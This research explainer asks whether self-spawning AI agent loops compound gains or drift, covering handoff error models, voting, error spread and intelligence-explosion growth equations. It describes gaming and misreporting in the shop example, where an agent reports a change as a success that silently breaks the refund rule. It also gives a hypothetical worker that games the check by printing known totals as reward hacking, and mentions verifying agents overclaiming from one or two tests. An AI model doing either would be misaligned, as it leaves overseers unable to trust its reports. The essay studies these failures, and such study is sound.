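# Do Self-Spawning Chains of AI Agents Improve or Drift When Left Running?

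## How agent loops work and what counts as improvement or drift

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and act over many steps towards a goal. Some agents can also start other agents, give each one part of the task, collect the results and begin again, with no fixed end. What happens when people leave such a loop running is an open question. Each cycle may build on the one before, so the work keeps improving, the loop may run out of useful things to do, or mistakes and misreadings from early cycles may carry into later ones until the agents are working on something nobody asked for.

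Developers care whether agent loops improve or drift because a loop that improves would turn computing power into finished work with very little human labour. Few people would be watching, however, so drift could go unnoticed.

### From one agent to many

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, the surrounding program that provides instructions, tools, memory and rules for starting other agents. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next action. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) describe this as a cycle of planning, tool use and reflection that continues until the agent meets a stopping condition.

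All of that text has to fit into the context window, the most that the model can take in at once, and an agent fills it quickly. Anthropic's guide for users of its coding tool, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, explains that every file the agent opens and every tangent it follows stays there. The quality of a model's answers can also fall as the text grows. The usual remedy is for the agent, then called the parent, to start a sub-agent with its own window, which does the reading and sends back only what matters. *Building multi-agent systems*, also from Anthropic, gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order. Doing this itself would add more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models count text) of purchase history to its window, while a sub-agent would send back only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. Delegating may also make a large problem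 easier by splitting it into pieces, and independent pieces can run at the same time.

A sub-agent, however, has little information beyond what its parent gives it. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent in Claude Code ordinarily starts without the conversation so far or the files its parent has read. It gets its own standing instructions, a task message written by the parent and, usually, the project's general instruction files. The exception is a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation. The sub-agent's work therefore depends heavily on the task message. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's advice of June 2025 that the message should contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Course slides from UT Austin include an example in which the sub-agent is to find out why a PDF of a schedule is out of date and return the cause,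 the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It may search two folders, but it must not edit anything or redesign the build system, and it must stop after one falsifiable cause or 12 minutes.

Sub-agents pass equally little back to their parent. In Lumer and colleagues' system, the parent receives its sub-agents' combined output but not their reasoning or tool calls. Information can be lost at every handoff, which is any point where one agent passes instructions, results or notes to another. Anthropic compares the effect to a game of telephone. In one of its experiments, which had separate agents for planning, implementing, testing and reviewing, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task.

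Delegation becomes recursive once sub-agents can start sub-agents. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from training models to delegate in this way. Its agent works by writing short programs, which can call a function named `launch_subagent`. The function takes a goal, starts a new copy of the same model on that goal, and returns the copy's output. The parent can launch copies one after another, when later pieces depend on earlier ones, or all at once. The result is a tree with the user's task at the root and one agent at every node. Each agent chooses how many sub-tasks to create and what goes into them, so the tree's shape isn't set in advance.

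A parent can also write a script that starts the sub-agents. In a small example from Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, one sub-agent lists every file in a folder, and the script then starts another sub-agent for each file to look for missing security checks. The script holds the loop and the intermediate results, so they take up no room in the parent's context window. In larger systems, the roles are often fixed. A planner divides and assigns the work, and each worker carries out one piece. The coding company Cursor has used this arrangement for large groups of agents.

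### One task, two levels down, three rounds

Suppose a shop's nightly sales report takes ten minutes to run, and the owner asks an agent to get it under two. The figures must not change, and refunds must still count against the day the shop paid them.

The agent works in rounds. In each round, it proposes a change, a gate evaluates the change, and the agent keeps or discards it based on the result. The gate can be a test suite, another model or a person. Here it is a script that runs the report on one past month, compares the totals with the known ones, and times a full run.

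In the first round, the main agent starts a sub-agent to find the slowest step in the ten-minute run and name the line of code responsible. The sub-agent must not edit anything and must stop after fifteen minutes. It discovers that the timings are in sixty long log files, which would overfill its context window, so it starts a second-level sub-agent to read them. The second-level sub-agent reports in one sentence that currency conversion takes six of the ten minutes on almost every night. The first-level sub-agent then finds the line, which fetches the exchange rate again for every sale, and reports this to the main agent, which never opens a log. A worker rewrites the line to fetch each rate once. The totals match and the time falls to four and a half minutes, so the main agent keeps the change and records it in a notes file.

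In round two, a worker makes two database queries run in parallel. The totals come out wrong, so the agent restores the old version and writes down that the idea failed. Without that note, a later round might well try it again.

By round three, the main agent's conversation has grown so long that the harness has replaced the early part with a summary. The summary includes the two-minute target but not the sentence about refunds. The next worker's brief therefore covers only speed and matching totals, and the worker removes a slow step that assigns refunds to days. The test month has no refunds, so the totals still match. The report runs in one minute fifty seconds and the change passes the gate. The agent reports success, but the shop's figures are wrong from that night on.

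In the example, the true score is how well the result matches the user's intention, and the measured score is how good it appears to be at the gate. The two scores moved together over the first two rounds, but in the third the measured score reached its best value while the true score dropped.

The shop's gate was an external check, meaning one whose evidence the agents can neither write nor alter, provided that no worker could edit the known totals or the timer. Such evidence can still be incomplete. Using another agent as the gate has further weaknesses. Anthropic has seen verifying agents run one or two tests, see them pass and declare the whole job sound. It also reports in *A harness for every task* (2026) that its model Claude tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them.

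### What a loop can change

The shop's agent changed a work product, in this case a program. A loop can also change the agent's harness by rewriting its instructions, adding a tool, or altering the script that starts its sub-agents. Some loops retrain the model itself, which changes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that calls the harness a scaffold, describes changes to the harness as typically faster and easier to undo than changes to the model.

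A faster sales report does not make an agent better at speeding up the next program, but a better search tool might. Changes to the harness are therefore the more natural place to look for compounding gains. They can also spread mistakes, because a bad line in a shared instruction file can reach every sub-agent that loads it. The boundary between work product and harness is somewhat blurred in practice. Tidy code is a work product that makes later work easier, and the notes from round two are already a small change to the agent's memory. Claude Code can give a sub-agent a folder of such notes that persists between conversations, and it loads up to the first 200 lines of the folder's main file each time the sub-agent starts.

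Loops that rewrite their own methods are much older than language models. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, generated and tested its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Ren and colleagues cite the criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, Lenat, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive "heuristic drift" by hand.

### Four outcomes

The invented figures below show the true score of four loops that all start at 40.

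| Outcome | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 40 | 42 | 45 | 50 | 58 | 71 |
| Steady addition | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Plateau | 40 | 50 | 56 | 58 | 59 | 59 |
| Decline | 40 | 46 | 49 | 47 | 42 | 35 |

Gains compound when they make later gains larger or easier. In steady addition, each round adds the same amount, for example five points. At a plateau, further rounds add little or nothing, and in a decline they undo earlier gains.

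Anyone who stopped all four loops after round two would rank the compounding one last and the plateauing one first, and would have little reason to suspect the one about to decline. Longer runs help, but the shape of a curve cannot show whether earlier improvements helped produce later ones, which is what compounding means. If someone swaps in a stronger model at round four, the scores may rise just as steeply with no help from the earlier rounds. To show compounding, a researcher has to compare agents that have the earlier improvements with agents that lack them. Scores can also hide improvement, because on a test with a maximum of 100 every loop eventually levels off, even one whose agents are still getting better.

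### Three things called drift

People use "drift" for at least three problems, and a loop can have one without the others.

Error accumulation happens when mistakes survive a round and later work builds on them. If the shop's agent then used the faulty report to forecast next year's sales, it could follow its instructions perfectly and still produce a worthless forecast.

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal it was given. In *A harness for every task*, Anthropic describes one way this happens. Over many turns, and especially after the harness has summarised a long conversation, the agent loses details of the original request. Special cases and prohibitions can be lost this way, as the sentence about refunds was. Anthropic's remedy is to hand the work to separate sub-agents, each with a fresh context window and a narrow goal. But this adds handoffs, which is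 where information gets lost according to Anthropic's own guidance on multi-agent systems. Delegation could therefore reduce goal drift or cause it, depending on whether more information is lost in a long conversation or between agents, which would have to be tested by experiment.

The remaining problem is that the measured score can diverge from the true score. In round three this happened by accident, because the worker had not been given the rule it broke. If it had recognised the test month and printed the known totals, that would have been reward hacking, which means raising the measured score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Divergence is the hardest of the three problems to notice from inside the loop, because the score that the agents and their users watch keeps improving.

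### From AutoGPT to scripted sub-agents

The current wave began on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT. It split a user's goal into sub-tasks and worked through them without waiting for further commands. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared at about the same time, and by mid-April Fortune (2023) was telling business readers that such tools could plan and run a marketing campaign. AutoGPT often repeated the same sub-task, which developers attributed to its poor memory of what it had already done. On the project's GitHub page, a contributor proposed dividing each task until the pieces fitted into the context window and giving each piece to a sub-agent. By June 2025 Anthropic had a research system in which a lead agent briefed sub-agents, although early versions, in the passage that Willison quotes, started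 50 sub-agents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. In late May 2026 the company released the dynamic workflows described above, in which Claude writes scripts that can start hundreds of sub-agents in a run. Anthropic reported in *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* that early users were already using them to search for bugs across whole codebases.

Almost all of these systems have limits. Gandhi and colleagues cap both the depth of the tree and the number of steps each agent may take. Lumer and colleagues allow three levels by default, as does Claude Code. A sample loop in Anthropic's guidance stops after three failed attempts, and a dynamic workflow may start at most 1,000 agents, a cap that Anthropic says "prevents runaway loops". An ordinary Claude Code session has no cap on the total, only a default limit of 20 sub-agents at a time. Other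 loops stop when they no longer make progress. In one of Anthropic's example prompts, the agents are to keep fixing errors until a check passes or two rounds in a row bring no progress. This rule ends a run at the first plateau, so nobody learns whether the eleventh round would have brought progress. It also would not stop the shop's agent in round three, when the measured score was still improving.

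Most published systems stop when they reach a budget of rounds, agents, tokens or hours. Any claim about what a loop would do if it ran indefinitely is therefore an extrapolation from runs that a person or a setting stopped.

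## Theory of errors in long chains of agents

A mathematical model can describe chains of agents that are too long to run within a budget, as long as its assumptions hold. The simplest model includes only handoffs, each of which preserves the user's intent with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. The intent then survives k handoffs with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the expected share of chains that have lost it is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

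With ε = 0.03, 14% of chains have lost the intent after 5 handoffs, 26% after 10 and 95% after 100. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the length at which a chain's success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is ln s / ln p, where p = 1 − ε. For a success rate of 50%, that gives 23 handoffs at p = 0.97, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Small gains in reliability per handoff can therefore allow chains to run many times longer at the same success rate.

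In a tree of agents, k is the number of handoffs that must all succeed, whether they happen in sequence or in parallel. If one agent briefs 100 workers directly, about three of the briefs will be wrong. If those three workers spoil only their own pieces, about 97% of the work is sound. But if one faulty piece ruins the whole, the chance of success is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, the same as in a single chain of 100 handoffs.

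### Where the simple model fails

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that nothing repairs them. All three assumptions can be wrong, so a chain may be more or less reliable than the formula predicts.

Errors are not independent if they share a cause. Suppose 3% of briefs contain a sentence that every copy of a model misreads, and the copies never misread the other briefs. The first handoff fails 3% of the time, and so does a chain of 100, because the later handoffs add no new failures. Long chains with shared errors therefore fail less often than the formula predicts, but shared errors are much harder to correct.

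The error rate can rise as a chain goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the more often it got turn 100 wrong, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to a wrong total.

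Larger models coped better with long histories, but their own past errors still made them more likely to make new ones. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the history also helped the other models. This supports giving each sub-agent a fresh context window, but it does not protect the sub-agent from mistakes in its brief.

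Repair has the largest effect on the long-run result. Suppose that at each handoff, an agent whose predecessor had lost the intent recovers it with probability r, perhaps by rereading the user's original message. The share of chains that have gone astray then levels off at ε/(ε + r) instead of climbing towards 100%. With ε = 0.03 and r = 0.1, that share is 17% after ten handoffs and never exceeds about 23%. But repair requires that agents can find the lost information. In the sales-report example, the worker could not have recovered the rule about refunds from its brief, because the brief no longer contained it.

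### The half-life of an agent

The research organisation METR has the best-known data on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against that time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

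Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that these curves follow the simple model, with minutes of human work in place of handoffs. If so, an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how much work it has already done. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

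If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes and the measured one was 15, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which a constant hazard would predict 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their success rate there was still above 20%.

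Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/c)^κ), where t is the length of the task and c sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the work proceeds if κ is below 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If agents really become less likely to fail the longer they have gone without failing, that would be good news for long loops. Ord also noted that METR's own type of curve fitted slightly better, and that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differed twentyfold.

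However, the hazard may only appear to fall. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 100 minutes, with a constant hazard within every task. The agent succeeds on 72% of 10-minute tasks, so it seems to fail 28% of the time in the first ten minutes. It succeeds on 25.0% of 100-minute tasks and 23.4% of 110-minute tasks, so only 7% of the runs that last 100 minutes seem to fail in the next ten. The hazard appears to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no Weibull or log-logistic success curve (METR uses the latter), however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

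Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way, none of the main estimates gave evidence of a falling hazard. For each of the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the estimates suggested that the hazard does not steadily fall. But this interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as those of a short one.

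Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where a program could check every step. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at lengths of 48 and 96. These results show that success rates on finished tasks are not enough to tell whether an agent becomes more or less error-prone as it works. The size of the effect may not carry over to METR's data, because these were not agent tasks.

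In the same experiments, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. Splitting up the work therefore helped when the second part started from a value known to be correct.

### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a task into its smallest steps and decides each one by vote. The system asks separate copies of a model for the next step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes only that answer to the next agent.

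To see how well this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, produces a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Since that ratio is the same for every pair, it is also the ratio between the total chances of a right and a wrong result. The right answer therefore wins with probability

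1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and a task of s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. For p = 0.99, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the winning margin makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer. Over a million steps, that gives the following results.

| Winning margin | Wrong steps | Average votes per step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
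| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

With a margin of 3 votes, the system gets about one step in a million wrong on average, so a million-step run fails more often than not. Raising the margin to 4 makes success very likely, and a task 99 times as long would need a margin of only 5. In general, the required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so keeping very long chains reliable takes fairly little extra voting per step if the assumptions hold.

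Meyerson and colleagues tested the scheme on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each agent received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so the researchers chose a margin of 3, and the system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

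Errors in the votes also had to be independent, and they very nearly were. When the researchers ran the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. The system reduced the number of such steps by discarding any answer that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs of faulty reasoning. One step still took 18 rounds of voting.

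The puzzle also suited voting because the prompt contained a complete strategy and every step had one right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for exact matches. But two agents that both repair a program correctly will rarely write the same code. The researchers calculated that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps an agent takes before each vote, because long answers seldom agree. Most sub-agents take many steps before they report back, so this kind of voting suits them poorly.

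### When every copy makes the same mistake

Voting works only if the right answer is more popular than any wrong one at every step. When a wrong answer is more popular, adding votes makes it more likely to win. If each vote on a step has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong votes all agree, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by 3 votes, and 2% of the time when it must lead by 10.

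*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 195 moves, compared with the million in the Hanoi run. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most of these moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. The table shows how often it completed the puzzle when a separate call handled each move, when the calls voted with a margin of 3, and when it used the paper's own method, also called LEAD.

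| Pieces per side | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Pushkin and Abbé call the problem a "no-recovery bottleneck". Each agent sees only the current position, so after a wrong move the next agent starts from the faulty board and cannot tell that anything went wrong. Hiding the history protects agents from the errors in it, but also removes the evidence they would need to detect a mistake.

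LEAD restores some of that context. It first asks for several independent answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, starting from both the current position and the one before. It discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, then votes among the rest. The model may get a move right as part of a longer sequence even if it gets that move wrong in isolation. With 13 pieces a side, this used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. LEAD can still fail when the first answers are unanimous but wrong, because it then doesn't look ahead.

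Different models tended to fail on different moves, so a mixed group of models might avoid some of these failures. A sub-agent that is a copy of its parent is likely to share its parent's weaknesses. A much simpler check would catch some errors. On its hardest moves, o4-mini typically left out one piece from a long row of the same colour, so the board it returned was too short. A one-line program that counted the squares would have caught this mistake, however many copies voted for it, but the experiment barred outside tools to test the model alone.

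### Errors that spread

When agents read one another's output, a mistake can reach several of them at once and later return to the one that made it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this spread much as epidemiologists model a disease. In each round, an agent that has accepted a false claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β and drops it with probability δ.

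Suppose every agent has d readers and few agents have accepted the claim so far. An agent that accepts it then convinces about βd others per round for an average of 1/δ rounds, or about βd/δ others in total. The error spreads if this total is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, for example, the error dies out if each agent has four readers, because each affected agent convinces an average of 0.8 others, but it spreads if each has six, because the average is then 1.2.

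Real teams are less regular, so Xie and colleagues replace d with the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections feed back on themselves. For a planner that exchanges messages with 100 workers who don't read each other's messages, the spectral radius is the square root of 100, or 10. In a tree where information only flows downwards, it is zero. A planner's mistake can still reach every agent below, but it cannot return to the planner and spread again. In agent loops it can, because workers send results back to the planner, which uses them to write the next briefs.

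Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four team structures. The estimates of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, while δ was never above 0.025. By the end, between 82% and 100% of the agents had accepted the false claim. These values describe only the fitted runs, and teams with better checks could have a much higher δ. But at β = 0.37, an agent with three readers convinces an average of 1.11 others in a single round, so the claim would keep spreading at first even if every agent dropped it one round after accepting it. Checking messages before they go out, which lowers β, would be more effective in such a team than correcting agents later.

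### Notes rewritten by copies of one model

The models so far treat an error as a loss and don't describe what replaces the lost information. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) explains a theorem, proved by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish in 2007, that describes this for chains in which each learner sees only data produced by the previous one. Every learner starts with the same prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to different possibilities before seeing any evidence. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule, adopts one possibility at random in proportion to the updated probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. In the long run, the probability that a learner adopts a given possibility approaches that possibility's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

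The proof relies on the prior reproducing itself. Suppose one learner's belief is a random draw from the prior, and it produces data according to that belief. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each belief produced those data. A second learner that draws its belief from these probabilities therefore has the same overall distribution of beliefs as the first, which is the prior. As long as any belief can eventually lead to any other, a chain that starts from a different distribution moves towards the prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) likens the process to Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that draws from a distribution in the same back-and-forth way.

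The shop owner's rule is that refunds count against the day the shop paid them. Suppose that, without instructions, the model would give this reading a 20% chance and give an 80% chance to counting refunds against the day of the original sale. In each round, a fresh copy of the model rewrites the notes after seeing only the previous version, and each version points to its writer's reading with 90% reliability. The first copy knows the owner's rule. The chance that a later copy still follows it is 63% after one rewrite, 43% after two, 23% after five and 20% after ten. By then the notes contain almost no trace of what the owner asked for, and the copies are following their own default. More careful notes only slow this drift. At 99% reliability, the chance is still 63% after ten rewrites but falls to 20% after a hundred.

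Drift of this kind would be hard to notice, because the final notes would look sensible to any copy of the same model. Unusual requirements would be most at risk, and they are often the reason for writing instructions. Drift can also happen quickly. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a simple model of language evolution with n equally likely languages, in which the chain stops learning anything new after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of n.

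Language models don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Researchers have used chains of this type to infer a model's priors, but according to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. A model might also always choose the more likely reading instead of choosing at random. In the example with 90% reliability, the chance of following the owner's rule would then settle at 50%, which differs from the prior but is equally unrelated to the owner's wishes.

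The remedy is to show every copy the owner's original message along with the latest notes. The message then becomes part of what each copy knows before it reads the notes. If the message is 99% reliable, it raises the chance of the right reading from 20% to 96%, and the chain settles at 96% instead.

Guo and colleagues ran a related experiment with training data in place of notes. Two language models each produced 50,000 passages of text, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, then repeated this for ten generations. Every generation started from the same original model, so only the text carried anything forward. One measure, how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so an experiment that ended at the third generation would have shown an improvement. Keeping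 only the 70% of passages in each generation that did best on tasks such as answering questions about their content prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not.

### What deeper recursion adds

Adding levels of delegation increases what agents can compute, even if each level is another chance to lose something. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a model that can delegate sub-problems to copies of itself.

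Suppose no single context may hold more than about S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input. A model that can neither recurse nor summarise must fit all its reasoning into one context, so it can solve only problems that a conventional computer could solve in roughly S² steps or fewer. If it can summarise its earlier reasoning and continue, it can solve any problem the computer could solve with about S units of memory, however long that takes. Recursion to a fixed depth gives exactly the same power as summarising. Recursion to unlimited depth lets the system solve any problem the computer could solve in a number of steps exponential in S, which is widely believed to be a larger class.

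The proof shows how agents with small contexts can carry out an enormous computation. To find out what a computer's memory holds at one position after step t, an agent needs to know only what a few neighbouring positions held after step t − 1, and it can ask copies of itself for those values. Each copy needs the original input, a step number and a position. Even in a computation of a million steps, the step number takes only 20 binary digits. The method can be slow, because the chain of calls may be as long as the computation and different branches may work out the same value repeatedly unless the system stores it.

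The theorem describes what agents can do if they never make mistakes. With a 3% chance of error at each call and no repair, a chain a million calls deep would almost certainly fail. The fixed depth limits in tools such as Claude Code also rule out the extra power the theorem describes.

Recursion helped in small experiments. Yang and colleagues trained the same small model in three ways to reproduce a solver's search through positions of Go on a 4×4 board. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive version reproduced 38.5% without a mistake, compared with 5.6% for a version that could erase and summarise its reasoning and 1.0% for one that kept everything in a single context. The recursive version also became much less accurate as the searches grew longer, down from 91.8% on searches like those in its training.

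## Theory of accumulated gains and automatic checks

A loop may also get better at making improvements. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design an even better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several feedback loops that could work this way, including one in which an AI system modifies its own harness.

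Suppose an agent changes its harness so that it reads its notes on failed ideas before proposing anything new. More of its next proposals will be good, and some of those may improve the harness again. Most published estimates of this kind of feedback concern a larger loop, in which AI systems help a company build its next model. The same equations can describe an agent and its harness, but the estimates may not apply.

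### How fast gains can grow

Let A be an agent's ability to produce improvements. In a simple growth model that Ord examines, the rate of improvement is a power of A:

dA/dt = kAᵐ

The constant k sets the speed, and m sets how strongly ability feeds back into progress. With m = 0, ability rises by the same amount every week. With m = ½, each week's gain is larger than the last, so the gains compound, but they shrink as a percentage of A. With m = 1, the percentage stays constant and growth is exponential. With m above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since some limit would make the mathematical model fail before then.

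Two opposing effects determine m. A more capable system supplies more research effort, but each further improvement is harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra effort brings, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because halving the computing power a system needs allows twice as many copies to run. Then m equals 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort", is above 1.

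In Chan and colleagues' example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and the growth rate rises to more than ten times its starting value. If β were larger than λ by the same amount, each doubling would take 31% longer than the one before. Nine doublings would then take twelve and a half years, and the growth rate would fall to less than a tenth of its starting value.

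Even the slow loop never stops improving in this model. A true plateau requires a ceiling or a bottleneck, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes both. A routine that already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency. A bottleneck arises when agents can improve only part of a job. If a job has two steps of equal length and agents can speed up only one, making that step ten times faster makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast, and making it a hundred times faster raises this only to 1.98. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless agents start to improve the other step too. A loop that changes only the harness seems especially likely to stall this way, because the model inside it stays the same.

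### Estimates and objections

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that an explosion is possible. Their main evidence on returns comes from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho and Whitfill compared software progress in three fields of AI with the number of papers published in each (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025). The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the fields the plausible range extended below 1.

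Ho and Whitfill distrust these figures, partly because research also needs computing power for experiments, and better software does not add chips. They estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of the research input. If computing power stays fixed, extra AI labour might bring only a third of the returns, which would put all their estimates below 1.

The objection is weaker if clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence of this in spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated how strongly the ratio of computing power to staff responds to changes in their relative price. A value above 1 means that one can largely replace the other, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of either holds back research.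 Their basic model gave 2.58, but when they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models, they got −0.10, which is effectively zero. An intelligence explosion is plausible under the first estimate, but under the second it would require ideas to become easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible. The analysis had only 27 data points and assumed the same ratio of research to training compute at every company, so it cannot settle which model is right.

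A bottleneck can also leave a lot of room for growth. Tom Davidson points out in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that under one standard formula in which labour and compute complement each other, unlimited AI labour would still make software progress about 30 times as fast.

Experiments take time as well as chips. Ord calls the time one trip around the loop takes the generation time, and proves that A cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential. But an agent whose gate takes ten minutes can complete at most 144 consecutive rounds a day, however good it becomes. Training a new model can take three months or more, so a loop that only changes a harness can go through far more rounds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence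 explosion?* argues, however, that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep shortening them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, from efficiency, how much they produce per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. The returns on both must therefore be above 1.

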